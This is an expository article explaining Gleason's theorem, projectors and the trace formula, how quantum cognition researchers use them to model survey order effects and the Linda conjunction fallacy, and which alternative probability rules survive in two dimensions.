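# Gleason's Theorem and the Trace Formula in Quantum Models of Human Choice

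## What are projectors and the trace formula, and why use them to describe human choices?

Gleason's theorem, which the American mathematician Andrew Gleason proved in 1957, concerns vector spaces of three or more dimensions in which directions stand for the possible answers to questions. It shows that only one formula gives those answers consistent probabilities. Physicists have used this formula, called the Born rule, since 1926 to predict the results of measurements on atoms and particles. More recently, psychologists and economists have applied it to how people judge likelihoods, answer surveys and make choices. Researchers in this field, called quantum cognition, often cite Gleason's theorem to show that their probability rule is not arbitrary.

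Researchers who build quantum models of human choice borrow only the mathematics of quantum theory. In their textbook *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision* (second edition, 2025), Busemeyer and Bruza call themselves "agnostic toward the quantum mind hypothesis", the idea that quantum processes go on in the brain. They compare their practice with neural models that treat activation as growing smoothly, although a real neuron either fires or does not.

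### A question as a set of axes

Ordinary three-dimensional space is enough to introduce the tools. A unit vector is an arrow of length 1, so the squares of its three coordinates add up to 1. A ray is the direction of a unit vector, ignoring sign, so (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) lie on the same ray. Three unit vectors at right angles to one another form a basis, like the three edges that meet at the corner of a box. Because the box can be turned to any angle, there are infinitely many bases.

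In a quantum model of choice, a basis stands for a complete question with mutually exclusive answers, and each ray in it stands for one answer. Suppose a café asks a customer, "Coffee, tea or nothing?" A modeller might let (1, 0, 0) stand for coffee, (0, 1, 0) for tea and (0, 0, 1) for nothing. The customer's state of mind before answering is another unit vector, say ψ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), chosen here to make the arithmetic easy.

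The probability of an answer is the squared length of ψ's perpendicular projection onto the answer's ray. The matrix that performs this projection is called a projector. For a unit vector v along the ray, it is vvᵀ (v as a column times v as a row), which turns ψ into a multiple of v. The coffee projector turns ψ into (2/3, 0, 0), so the probability of coffee is 4/9. Tea also has probability 4/9, and choosing nothing has probability 1/9. These probabilities add up to 1 because ψ has length 1 and, by Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its projections onto any three perpendicular axes.

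A less specific answer can correspond to a plane instead of a single ray. "Some drink", meaning coffee or tea, corresponds to the plane that contains the coffee and tea rays. The projector onto that plane is the sum of the coffee projector and the tea projector. It turns ψ into (2/3, 2/3, 0), whose squared length is 8/9, the probability of coffee plus the probability of tea. In general, the probability of getting any one of several perpendicular answers is the sum of their probabilities, a property called additivity. A yes/no question is represented by a projector A for "yes" and I − A for "no", where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) gives this as the field's standard way to model a yes/no question.

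The café could instead ask, "Drink it here, take it away, or nothing?" The modeller represents this place question by another basis, which keeps the ray for "nothing" and rotates the other two axes by 45 degrees.

| Answer | Ray or plane | Shadow of ψ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 0, 0) | 4/9 |
| Tea | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2/3, 0) | 4/9 |
| Drink it here | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2/3, 2/3, 0) | 8/9 |
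| Take it away | (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Nothing (in both questions) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1/3) | 1/9 |
| Some drink (in both questions) | all vectors (x, y, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, 0) | 8/9 |

The drink question gives probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the place question gives 8/9, 0 and 1/9. "Nothing" is an answer to both questions and has probability 1/9 in each. "Some drink" has probability 8/9 in each, because the rays for "here" and "away" span the same plane as the rays for coffee and tea, although the two questions divide that plane differently. This property is called noncontextuality, which means that the probability of an answer depends only on its projector and not on which other answers complete the question. It follows from the geometry, because the calculation for "nothing" uses only ψ and one ray. Experiments are needed to find out whether real customers would say "nothing"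 equally often to both questions.

### The trace formula

So far the state has been a single ray, called a pure state. Modellers often need a broader kind of state, for instance because customers differ. Suppose no customer is undecided like ψ, and instead 4/9 have settled on coffee, 4/9 on tea and 1/9 on nothing. The state of a customer picked at random is then a mixed state, a weighted average of pure states.

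One cannot average the arrows themselves, since an arrow and its opposite stand for the same state and would cancel. The thing to average is the projector onto each arrow. For ψ that projector is the matrix ψψᵀ, with rows (4/9, 4/9, 2/9), (4/9, 4/9, 2/9) and (2/9, 2/9, 1/9). For the mixture of settled customers the average is a matrix with 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both are density operators, written ρ: symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues and with trace 1, the trace being the sum of the diagonal entries. (In general the coordinates may be complex numbers, and the word for "symmetric" is then "Hermitian". Real numbers are enough for everything here.)

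The trace formula covers both kinds of state. The probability of the answer with projector A is

P(A) = tr(ρA),

the trace of the product of the two matrices. For a pure state this is just the squared length of the shadow. For "some drink", for example, multiplying by A keeps the first two columns of ψψᵀ and wipes out the third, so the trace is 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/9, as before.

The undecided customer and the settled crowd both give probabilities of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 on the drink question. On the place question, the crowd gives 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 again, but the undecided customer, ψ, gives 8/9, 0 and 1/9. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are zero for the crowd. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, relate this distinction between pure and mixed states to the one between risk and ignorance.

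### Incompatible questions

Researchers across the field interpret this mathematics psychologically in much the same way. In *The rational status of quantum cognition* (Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2017), a vector represents the mental state, subspaces represent the possible answers, and the squared length of the vector's projection onto an answer's subspace is the probability of that answer. In *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), the state vector represents a memory trace formed from the person's prior knowledge and the story they have just heard. Like the café example, that model describes one state in two different three-dimensional bases.

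Such a model differs from ordinary probability because it uses several bases. A classical model assigns probabilities to a single list of possibilities (coffee here, coffee to go, tea here, tea to go, nothing). The quantum model has no such list, because the projectors for "coffee" and "here" do not commute, which means that the result depends on the order in which they are applied. Questions whose projectors do not commute are called incompatible. A customer who is certain of coffee has the state (1, 0, 0), which gives "here" and "away" a probability of 1/2 each.

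It follows that the order of the questions can matter. Calculating the size of the effect requires a rule for how answering changes the state. The usual choice is Lüders' rule, an assumption separate from the trace formula, under which the state ρ becomes AρA divided by tr(ρA) after the answer A. For a pure state, this means projecting ψ with A and rescaling the result to length 1. If a person in state ψ is asked about the drink first, "coffee" has probability 4/9, and that answer changes the state to (1, 0, 0). "Here" then has probability 1/2, so the pair of answers has probability 2/9. If the person is asked about the place first, "here" has probability 8/9, and that answer changes the state to (1, 1, 0)/√2. "Coffee" then has probability 1/2, so the same pair has probability 4/9, twice as much. If the projectors commuted, as those for "coffee" and "some drink" do, the order would make no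 difference.

### The findings that led psychologists here

One of the two best-known findings comes from the Linda task. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictitious woman of 31, single, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85%. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so in ordinary probability the combination can never be the more probable of the two. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. They tried hard to eliminate the error, but 57% still rated the combination higher when the other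 option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". When people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the combination. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale.

Later studies still find the effect, but its size varies. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found the error in 58% of students answering alone without incentives and in 33% of those who stood to earn $4 for the correct answer. Among paid students who could first discuss the question in groups of three, the rate was about 10%. In a preregistered study with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda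 fit a description. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". A parallel story about a man called James showed no such effect. Researchers also disagree about how people interpret the question, since a reader who sees both options may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Pothos and colleagues accept that such conversational cues matter, but point to studies that listed this reading as an explicit option and still found high rates of error. Quantum models are attractive here because, if "feminist" and "bank teller" belong to incompatible questions, answering "feminist" first can make "bank teller" more likely than it was from the description alone.

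The other finding is that survey answers depend on the order of the questions. Pollsters measure this by asking half the sample in one order and half in the other. Gallup does this routinely, and Moore, in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?*, describes a case where it changed the conclusion. Overall, 54% of Americans thought the Bush administration had not done enough to prevent terrorist attacks and 62% thought so of the Clinton administration, but once Moore looked at the question order it seemed that people might blame the two about equally. These effects can be large. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they had just been asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush, and 78% did when that question had not come first.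 The favourite example in the quantum literature is a pair of questions on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore are honest. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* draws the questions as two pairs of axes at an angle to each other, so that answering about one man changes the position from which a respondent judges the other.

Order effects rule out a model in which people hold fixed opinions on both topics and simply report them, because then "yes to both" would be equally common whichever question came first. Ordinary probability can still accommodate these effects, since a classical modeller can say that the earlier question changed the circumstances and use a separate distribution for each order. Pothos and colleagues grant this, but object that such adjustments typically come after the fact, whereas the geometry of a quantum model restricts how the distributions may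 differ. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested one such restriction on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it.

### Why this formula?

Blutner and beim Graben, who favour the quantum approach, warn that its extra parameters can let a modeller fit the data without explaining them. The modeller chooses the rays and the state, and also borrows from physics the rule of squaring lengths to get probabilities. Physicists can justify that rule with a century of measurements on particles, but a psychologist who makes no claim about physics in the brain needs another justification.

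There are other ways to get probabilities from vectors. One is to divide the absolute value of each coordinate by the sum of the absolute values. The state ψ then gives "nothing" a probability of 1/5 in the drink question but about 0.26 in the place question, where the coordinates are 0.94, 0 and 0.33. Using fourth powers instead of squares gives "nothing" 1/33 in the drink question and 1/65 in the place question. Under both rules, the chance that a customer wants nothing depends on how the café divides up the drinks, whereas squaring gives the same chance in both questions.

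That rules out only two alternatives, and there are infinitely many. A rule need not start from a state vector. It could assign a number between 0 and 1 to every ray in the space by any recipe, however irregular, as long as the numbers add up to 1 over every basis. Gleason's theorem addresses whether any such rule exists other than the trace formula.

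## What exactly does Gleason's theorem say?

The Harvard mathematician George Mackey was already asking this question in the late 1940s. He wanted to build quantum mechanics on a few simple axioms and wondered whether Born's rule involved an arbitrary choice. As Chernoff recounts in *Andy Gleason and quantum mechanics*, Mackey did not try very hard to solve the problem because he had no idea how to attack it, but he discussed it with several experts. One of them, Irving Segal, mentioned it to a graduate class in Chicago around 1949 or 1950. Richard Kadison, a student in the class, realised that other rules are possible in two dimensions, where each ray belongs to only one basis, so the probabilities for one basis put no limits on those for another.

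The case of three or more dimensions was still open in 1956, when Gleason sat in on Mackey's graduate course and took up the problem "with intense ferocity". Kadison, then visiting MIT, gave him the hint that great circles on a sphere intersect, and that these intersections force relations between the probabilities of different rays. Gleason later told Chernoff that one step of the proof took him most of the summer. He published the result in 1957 as *Measures on the Closed Subspaces of a Hilbert Space* (reprinted 1975).

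### Two versions of the theorem

A Hilbert space is a vector space with lengths and angles, such as ordinary three-dimensional space. Its subspaces are the lines, planes and larger flat parts through the origin, and each has its own projector. A measure, in Gleason's sense, assigns a non-negative number to every subspace, so that the number for the subspace spanned by mutually perpendicular subspaces is the sum of their numbers. If the whole space is assigned 1, the numbers are probabilities.

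The version for projectors runs as follows. Take a real or complex Hilbert space of three or more dimensions. Let μ assign to every projector A a number μ(A) ≥ 0, with μ(I) = 1 and with μ(A + B) = μ(A) + μ(B) whenever A and B are perpendicular. Then there is exactly one density operator ρ such that

μ(A) = tr(ρA) for every projector A.

The version for rays uses a frame function, which assigns a number f(x) to every unit vector x so that the numbers in every basis have the same total. If the numbers are non-negative and the total is 1, there is exactly one density operator ρ with f(x) = xᵀρx for every x. (In a complex space, xᵀ also conjugates each coordinate.) Gleason called a frame function of this form regular.

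Moretti and Pastorello (2012), in *Generalized Complex Spherical Harmonics, Frame Functions, and Gleason Theorem*, also state the theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. In that case, additivity must hold for infinite lists of perpendicular projectors, and the space must have a basis that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The two versions are equivalent. To get from projectors to rays, let f(x) be the probability of the projector xxᵀ. The projectors of a basis add up to I, so by additivity the values of f add up to 1.

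To extend f from rays to projectors, we need a probability for each subspace. For a plane, the natural choice is f(x) + f(y), where x and y are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. A plane contains infinitely many such pairs, and they must all give the same total. In three dimensions they do, because each pair forms a basis with the unit vector z perpendicular to the plane, so f(x) + f(y) = 1 − f(z). In the café of the previous section, the probabilities of coffee and tea add up to 1 minus the probability of "nothing", and so do those of "here" and "away". Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, extends the argument to subspaces of any size. The sign of a vector doesn't matter, because replacing x by −x in a basis leaves the other vectors unchanged, which means f(−x) = f(x). Once f(x) = xᵀρx holds for rays, adding f over an orthonormal basis of a subspace gives tr(ρA), where A is the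 subspace's projector. Benedetto, Koprowski and Nolan (2020), in *A Generalization of Gleason's Frame Function for Quantum Measurement*, derive the projector version in this way.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. For any density operator ρ, the values xᵀρx over an orthonormal basis add up to the trace of ρ, which is 1 whichever basis is used, so every density operator gives a frame function. The hard part is proving that there are no other non-negative frame functions.

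### What Gleason assumed and what he did not

Accounts of quantum theory usually start from three postulates: states are density operators, measurements are sets of perpendicular projectors, and the trace formula gives the probabilities. Wright and Weigert (2018), in *A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements*, point out that Gleason derived the other two from the postulate about measurements alone. Nobody therefore has to assume that a person or a particle has a state, because the density operator ρ follows from the theorem and summarises the probabilities. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, prefer Gleason's derivation of the Born rule to all similar ones for this reason.

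Gleason did not assume continuity either, meaning that a ray's probability changes only slightly when the ray turns slightly. He proved that continuity follows from his conditions, so no rule that meets them can give one ray a probability of 0.9 and a ray a thousandth of a degree away 0.1. He also assumed nothing about particles, energy or time, which is why a psychologist can use the theorem.

Gleason assumed that the rule covers every projector on a real or complex space of at least three dimensions, and that it is additive, never negative, and noncontextual. Dropping any of these assumptions allows other rules.

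### Every projector

A rule that covers the answers to only some list of questions is not enough. Rieder and Svozil, in *Probability distributions and Gleason's Theorem*, describe an example that R. Wright published in 1978. It has five questions in three-dimensional space, each with three answers, arranged in a ring so that each question shares one answer with the next. The five shared answers each have probability 1/2, and the five unshared answers have probability 0. The probabilities for each question then add up to 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, and a shared answer has the same probability in both of its questions.

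No density operator produces these numbers. Under the trace formula, a ray has probability 0 only if it is perpendicular to every pure state in the mixture. The five unshared rays do not all lie in one plane, so no state is perpendicular to all of them. The assignment is possible only because it covers ten rays, and by Gleason's theorem nobody can extend it to the rest of the space. A psychology experiment also asks a finite number of questions, so even perfectly additive and noncontextual answers would not have to fit the trace formula.

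### Additivity

Gleason required additivity only for perpendicular answers, which can be answers to the same question. John von Neumann had derived the trace formula in 1932 from the much stronger assumption that the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages, even when the quantities belong to incompatible questions. That assumption makes the proof short, since any linear function of a matrix can be written as a trace.

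The café example shows why the assumption is hard to defend. If "coffee" and "here" are each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, the two scores can add up to 0, 1 or 2. But the sum of the two projectors is a matrix with eigenvalues 0, 0.29 and 1.71, and in quantum theory the eigenvalues are the possible results of a measurement. The summed matrix therefore represents a third question with its own results, and it is not obvious why its average should be related to the averages of the other two. Grete Hermann, a student of the mathematician Emmy Noether, criticized von Neumann's argument soon after he published it. Her criticism does not apply to Gleason, who made no assumption about sums of incompatible quantities. In three or more dimensions, von Neumann's assumption follows from Gleason's theorem, because the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces.

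Without any additivity there are many other rules. Zhang's example is

μ(A) = (tr A / d)²,

where d is the number of dimensions of the space and tr A is the number of dimensions of the subspace. In the café, coffee, tea and "nothing" each get 1/9, "some drink" gets 4/9, and the whole space gets 1. The rule is noncontextual, since it uses nothing but the projector. But "some drink" is twice as probable as coffee and tea together.

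Zhang uses this rule against the physicists Logiurato and Smerzi's 2012 claim that additivity follows from noncontextuality. Whether the claim holds depends on what "normalised" means. If it means only that the whole space has probability 1, Zhang's rule is normalised and the claim is false. Logiurato and Smerzi took it to mean that the probabilities of the answers to every question add up to 1, which already contains additivity. The probabilities of coffee, tea and "nothing" then add up to 1, and so do those of "some drink" and "nothing". If "nothing" has the same probability in both questions, the probability of "some drink" must equal that of coffee plus that of tea.

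Zhang also examines four other well-known derivations of the Born rule and finds that each either uses additivity, sometimes implicitly, or has problems because it does not. Zhang concludes that the rule cannot be derived from assumptions without any probabilistic content. That seems right at least for Gleason's theorem, which assumes that numbers are attached to the answers and that they add up, and then uses the geometry of the space to determine which numbers are possible.

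### Noncontextuality

Gleason's paper does not state this assumption clearly, but the notation implies it, since μ depends only on the projector. Dropping the assumption means letting the probability of an answer depend on the whole question.

The simplest rule of this kind, which Zhang calls the Equal rule, gives each of N answers the probability 1/N. If the café asks, "Coffee, tea or nothing?", each answer gets 1/3. If it asks, "A drink or nothing?", each gets 1/2. Probabilities add up consistently within each question, but the probability of "nothing" has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. If the café asks only questions with three answers, the Equal rule gives 1/3 to every ray, as does the trace formula when ρ is the identity matrix divided by 3. The inconsistency arises when the café asks questions with different numbers of answers.

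A rule that Barnum and colleagues discuss fails even among questions with three answers. It divides the probability equally among the answers whose rays are not perpendicular to the state. For the undecided customer of the previous section, with state (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), it gives coffee, tea and "nothing" 1/3 each. In the place question, "away" is perpendicular to the state, so "here" and "nothing" get 1/2 each.

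Neither additivity nor noncontextuality implies the other. The Equal rule is additive within each question but contextual, while (tr A / d)² is noncontextual but not additive. Zhang explains that the two are easy to confuse because Gleason wrote additivity for a function of the projector alone, which already assumes noncontextuality. Writing out the context each time makes them separate assumptions. The distinction is useful for models of human choice because people could violate one without violating the other.

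### Non-negativity

The theorem is false without this assumption, which may look too obvious to mention because probabilities are never negative. A counterexample starts from a regular frame function such as f(x) = x₁², the probability of the ray x for someone who is certain of coffee. Applying a function φ with φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b) to the values of f gives another frame function, because the values of f add up to 1 over any basis and so the new values add up to φ(1).

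If φ only multiplies by a constant, this gives nothing new, but Benedetto and colleagues show how to construct other functions with the same property. They use a Hamel basis, a set of real numbers from which one can build every real number in exactly one way, as a finite sum of rational multiples. Such sets exist by the axiom of choice, although nobody can write one down. The function φ may take any value on each member of the set. Suppose 1 and √2 are members, and let φ(1) = 1 and φ(√2) = 100. The number 17 − 12√2 is about 0.03, and φ sends it to 17 − 1,200 = −1,183. A ray almost perpendicular to coffee then gets the value −1,183, while the values over every basis still add up to 1.

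According to Moretti and Pastorello, infinitely many unbounded frame functions exist in every finite dimension from three up. Benedetto and colleagues show that requiring only bounded values, a weaker condition than non-negativity, is enough to exclude them. They subtract the lowest value from the frame function f, apply Gleason's theorem to the resulting non-negative function, and add the constant back. The operator obtained this way may have negative eigenvalues. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this is the easiest of the assumptions to satisfy, and psychologists have no reason to worry about it.

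### What is unique

Gleason's theorem fixes the form of the probability rule but not the state ρ. In a real three-dimensional space, ρ is a symmetric matrix with six independent entries, and requiring a trace of 1 leaves five free parameters. In a complex three-dimensional space, the three diagonal entries are real and the three entries above the diagonal each have a real and an imaginary part. That makes nine numbers, or eight after fixing the trace. In d dimensions, the number of free parameters is d(d + 1)/2 − 1 for a real space and d² − 1 for a complex one. The parameter values are also restricted because ρ may not have negative eigenvalues.

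It follows that five well-chosen probabilities determine all the others in the real case. Rieder and Svozil recover ρ from a frame function by solving the equations f(x) = xᵀρx. In the café, the probabilities of coffee and tea are the first two diagonal entries, and the third is whatever remains of 1. The place question then gives the entry in the first row and second column:

ρ₁₂ = P(here) − ½P(coffee) − ½P(tea).

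For the undecided customer this is 8/9 − 4/9 = 4/9. For the crowd of settled customers, who have the same probabilities in the drink question, it is 4/9 − 4/9 = 0. The rays halfway between coffee and "nothing" and halfway between tea and "nothing" give the two remaining entries in the same way.

After that the modeller can no longer adjust anything, so the probability of a sixth ray tests the model. For example, the ray (2, 1, 0)/√5 must have probability 4/5 for the undecided customer and 4/9 for the crowd. This assumes the modeller has already decided which ray stands for which answer. Gleason's theorem has no bearing on that decision, and the modeller can also fit the angles between the rays to data.

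If one ray is certain, even the state is fixed. Suppose f(v) = 1. Every ray perpendicular to v belongs to some basis together with v, so it has probability 0. Each pure state in the mixture is then perpendicular to all those rays and must lie along v, which leaves only ρ = vvᵀ. Hence

f(x) = (v · x)²,

the squared cosine of the angle between x and v. A ray at 30 degrees to the certain one has probability 3/4, a ray at 45 degrees 1/2 and a ray at 60 degrees 1/4.

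This is a strong constraint. The café model puts "here" at 45 degrees to coffee, so a customer who is certain of coffee stays to drink it half the time. If such customers actually stayed nine times out of ten, the modeller would have to move the "here" ray to about 18 degrees from coffee. But the angle is the same in both directions, so the model would also predict that customers who are certain of staying order coffee nine times out of ten. No customer can be certain about everything, because certainty about one ray makes every other ray uncertain unless it is perpendicular to the first.

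## Why does the theorem fail in two dimensions?

In two dimensions, the trace formula gives consistent probabilities, but so do countless other rules. Some of these rules give every answer a probability of 0 or 1, so a customer could be certain about every question. This matters for psychology because a question with two answers seems to need only a plane, like the one in which the Clinton and Gore questions are drawn as two pairs of axes.

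The theorem fails in two dimensions because, as Kadison noticed, each ray has only one ray perpendicular to it and so belongs to only one basis. In three dimensions, the other two axes can rotate around a ray, and each position gives a new basis. Gleason said that bases which share a ray "intertwine". In two dimensions no bases intertwine, whether the coordinates are real or complex.

A frame function on a plane therefore only has to assign values that add up to 1 to each pair of perpendicular rays. Benedetto and colleagues recall Gleason's remark that the values on a quarter of the circle are arbitrary. For each angle from 0° up to, but not including, 90°, we can pick any number between 0 and 1, and the ray 90° further round gets 1 minus that number.

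The trace formula allows far less choice. In a real plane it always has the form

f(θ) = ½ + ½ r cos 2(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the direction of the most probable answer and r lies between 0 and 1, with r = 1 for a pure state. The probabilities of two rays, neither parallel nor perpendicular, fix both numbers, and a third ray tests the formula. In a plane, such tests are the only support the formula can get. Rieder and Svozil think that for this reason it would be very interesting to look for violations of the Born rule in two dimensions.

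### Other rules in the plane

Suppose a café customer must choose an answer when asked "Hot or cold?" or "Sweet or plain?" A modeller represents the answers as axes in a plane, with hot at 0°, cold at 90°, sweet at 30° and plain at 120°. If the customer is certain to choose hot, the trace formula gives sweet a probability of cos² 30° = 0.75. Other rules that also make hot certain can give sweet any probability from 0 to 1.

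Wright and Weigert mention a simple counterexample that gives one ray probability 1, its orthogonal partner 0 and every other ray ½. It describes a customer who has decided on a hot drink and tosses a coin over every other question, even one whose axes differ from those of the hot-drink question by a thousandth of a degree. A person could conceivably behave this way, but the trace formula cannot produce these probabilities.

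The sudden jump in this rule is not essential. A smooth alternative is

f(θ) = (1 + cos 6θ)/2.

Turning a ray by 90° adds 540° to 6θ, which reverses the sign of the cosine, so the probabilities for each perpendicular pair add up to 1. Hot still gets 1 and cold 0, but sweet now gets 0 instead of 0.75. At 60° the probability is 1 again, so the customer is certain of two answers that are neither the same nor perpendicular, which no density operator allows. Benedetto and colleagues also prove that no density operator gives this function, by counting zeros. A function of the form xᵀρx has at most four zeros on the circle unless it is zero everywhere, and this one has six. Replacing 6 with 10, 14, 18 and so on also gives counterexamples, while replacing it with 2 gives cos² θ, which agrees with the trace formula.

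The Bloch sphere, a picture of all the rays in a two-dimensional complex space, can help show how someone can be certain about everything. It represents each ray as a point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The picture doubles angles, so rays 30° apart become points 60° apart as seen from the centre, and perpendicular rays become opposite points. If hot is the north pole, cold is the south pole, and the rays at 45° to both lie on the equator. A question with two answers is an axis through the centre, with one answer at each end. The rays with real coordinates form a circle through the poles.

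Mixed states are points inside the sphere, and the even mixture of hot and cold is the centre. If r is the arrow from the centre to the state and n is the arrow from the centre to the answer, the trace formula becomes P(n) = ½(1 + r · n). For a pure state, r · n is the cosine of the angle between the arrows.

The hemisphere rule assigns probability 1 to every answer in the hemisphere centred on a chosen point m of the sphere, and 0 to every answer in the other hemisphere. Opposite points lie in opposite hemispheres, so one of the two answers to each question gets 1 and the other gets 0. On the boundary, we choose which point of each opposite pair gets 1, and the other gets 0. If m is the point for hot, the customer is certain to give any answer whose ray lies within 45° of hot, including sweet.

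Fiorentino and Weigert (2025), in *Gleason's Theorem for a Qubit as Part of a Composite System*, give this as an example of what the theorem cannot exclude in two dimensions: definite answers to incompatible questions. (A qubit is a physical system with a two-dimensional space.)

A crowd of such customers can reproduce the trace formula. Suppose each customer has their own point m on the half-circle centred on hot, at an angle φ between −90° and 90°, and the density of customers at φ is ½ cos φ. The point for sweet is at 60°, so customers with φ above −30° answer "sweet", and their share is ½(1 + sin 30°) = 0.75. The same calculation gives ½(1 + cos δ) for an answer whose point is at angle δ, which is the trace formula for a customer in the pure state "hot". Yet every customer in this crowd has a fixed opinion on every question. We therefore cannot infer from the frequencies of answers to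 single questions in a plane that people lack fixed opinions, although we can infer it from order effects.

In three or more dimensions, nobody can have a definite answer to everything in this sense. Gleason's theorem implies this because the trace formula varies smoothly from ray to ray and cannot jump from 0 to 1. Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved it with a finite set of rays in 1967. Svozil (2019), in *Mathematical Methods of Theoretical Physics*, describes a later version with 18 rays in a real four-dimensional space. The rays form nine bases, and each ray belongs to exactly two of them. If every ray had the value 0 or 1, each basis would contain exactly one 1, so adding up the 1s in all the bases would give nine. This is impossible because the sum counts each ray twice and must therefore be even.

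One might expect a sensible rule to make an answer steadily less likely as its ray turns away from the state. The fourth-power rule does this, unlike (1 + cos 6θ)/2, which swings up and down, and the hemisphere rule, which jumps. It takes the fourth power of each of the state's coordinates and divides it by the sum of the fourth powers. Suppose the trace formula gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These are the squares of the coordinates, so the fourth powers are 0.64 and 0.04, and the rule gives 0.64/0.68 = 0.941 and 0.04/0.68 = 0.059. The rule exaggerates a person's leanings, but it agrees with the trace formula at 0, ½ and 1 and never differs from it by more than about 15 percentage points. Zhang uses it as a counterexample to the physicist David Deutsch's derivation of the Born rule from decision theory, because it satisfies all of Deutsch's postulates in two dimensions.

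The physicist F. De Zela claimed in 2016 that two mild extra conditions would rescue the theorem: similar rays have similar probabilities, and each state is certain of its own answer. Hall (2016), in *Comment on "Gleason-Type Theorem for Projective Measurements, Including Qubits"*, refuted this with the rule ½(1 + x³), where x is the cosine of the angle between state and answer on the Bloch sphere. Both Hall and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Why qubits are exceptional in Gleason's theorem*, describe the general recipe, which is

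P = ½[1 + f(x)],

where f takes values between −1 and 1, f(1) = 1 and f(−x) = −f(x). Opposite points have opposite values of x, so the two probabilities add up to 1. All the rules above fit this recipe. The table gives their probabilities for rays at various angles from a state that is certain of hot.

| Rule | f(x) | 15° | 30° (sweet) | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace formula | x | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
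| Hall's cubic rule | x³ | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Fourth powers | 2x/(1 + x²) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| (1 + cos 6θ)/2 | 4x³ − 3x | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Certain or coin toss | 0 unless x = ±1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hemisphere | sign of x | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Adding a third dimension

The fourth-power rule fails when two questions share an answer. For the undecided customer with state (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), it gives "nothing" a probability of 1/33 in the drink question but 1/65 in the place question.

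The fourth power for "nothing" is 1/81 in both questions, but its probability differs because the sum in the denominator is 33/81 in the drink question and 65/81 in the place question. The sum of the squares, by contrast, is 1 in every basis. The fourth-power sum also depends on the basis in two dimensions, but the rule is still noncontextual there because each ray belongs to only one basis and so has only one denominator.

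Comparing each answer only with its denial, as if the question were "Coffee or not?", restores noncontextuality but violates additivity. If the trace formula gives an answer probability p, its new probability is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). "Nothing" then gets 1/65 in every question, but coffee and tea get 16/41 each, so the total for the drink question is about 0.80 instead of 1.

Every attempt to reshape the trace formula in this way fails. Suppose a rule replaces each probability p by some g(p), with g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0. In a plane the only condition is g(p) + g(1 − p) = 1. In three dimensions some state gives three perpendicular answers any probabilities p, q and s that add up to 1, so g(p) + g(q) + g(s) must also be 1. Since s = 1 − p − q, the plane's condition gives g(s) = 1 − g(p + q), and therefore

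g(p) + g(q) = g(p + q).

Splitting 1 into n equal parts gives g(1/n) = 1/n, and so g(p) = p for every fraction. Because g is never negative, g(p + q) is at least g(p), so g never decreases, and therefore g(p) = p for irrational p too. Sassoli de Bianchi proves the corresponding result for the function f in every dimension of three or more. The argument covers only rules that depend solely on the angle between a state and a ray. Gleason's theorem also covers rules that don't assume a state, and its proof is much harder.

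### Two answers do not mean two dimensions

The question "Some drink or nothing?" has two answers, but in the three-dimensional café a plane represents the answer "some drink". The theorem applies to this question because "nothing" is also an answer to the drink question and the place question. If the café's probabilities are additive and noncontextual for every question, the undecided customer must say "nothing" with probability 1/9, so the fourth-power value of 1/65 is impossible.

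Both answers can also be planes. Fiorentino and Weigert consider a four-dimensional space that combines two systems with two dimensions each. Its basis could be coffee here, coffee to go, tea here and tea to go, so that "coffee" is the plane spanned by the first two rays. A question can keep the coffee plane as one answer and split the tea plane into any two perpendicular rays, which gives infinitely many questions. They all share the answer "coffee", so its probability can't be chosen freely, whereas it could be if coffee and tea were two perpendicular rays in a plane.

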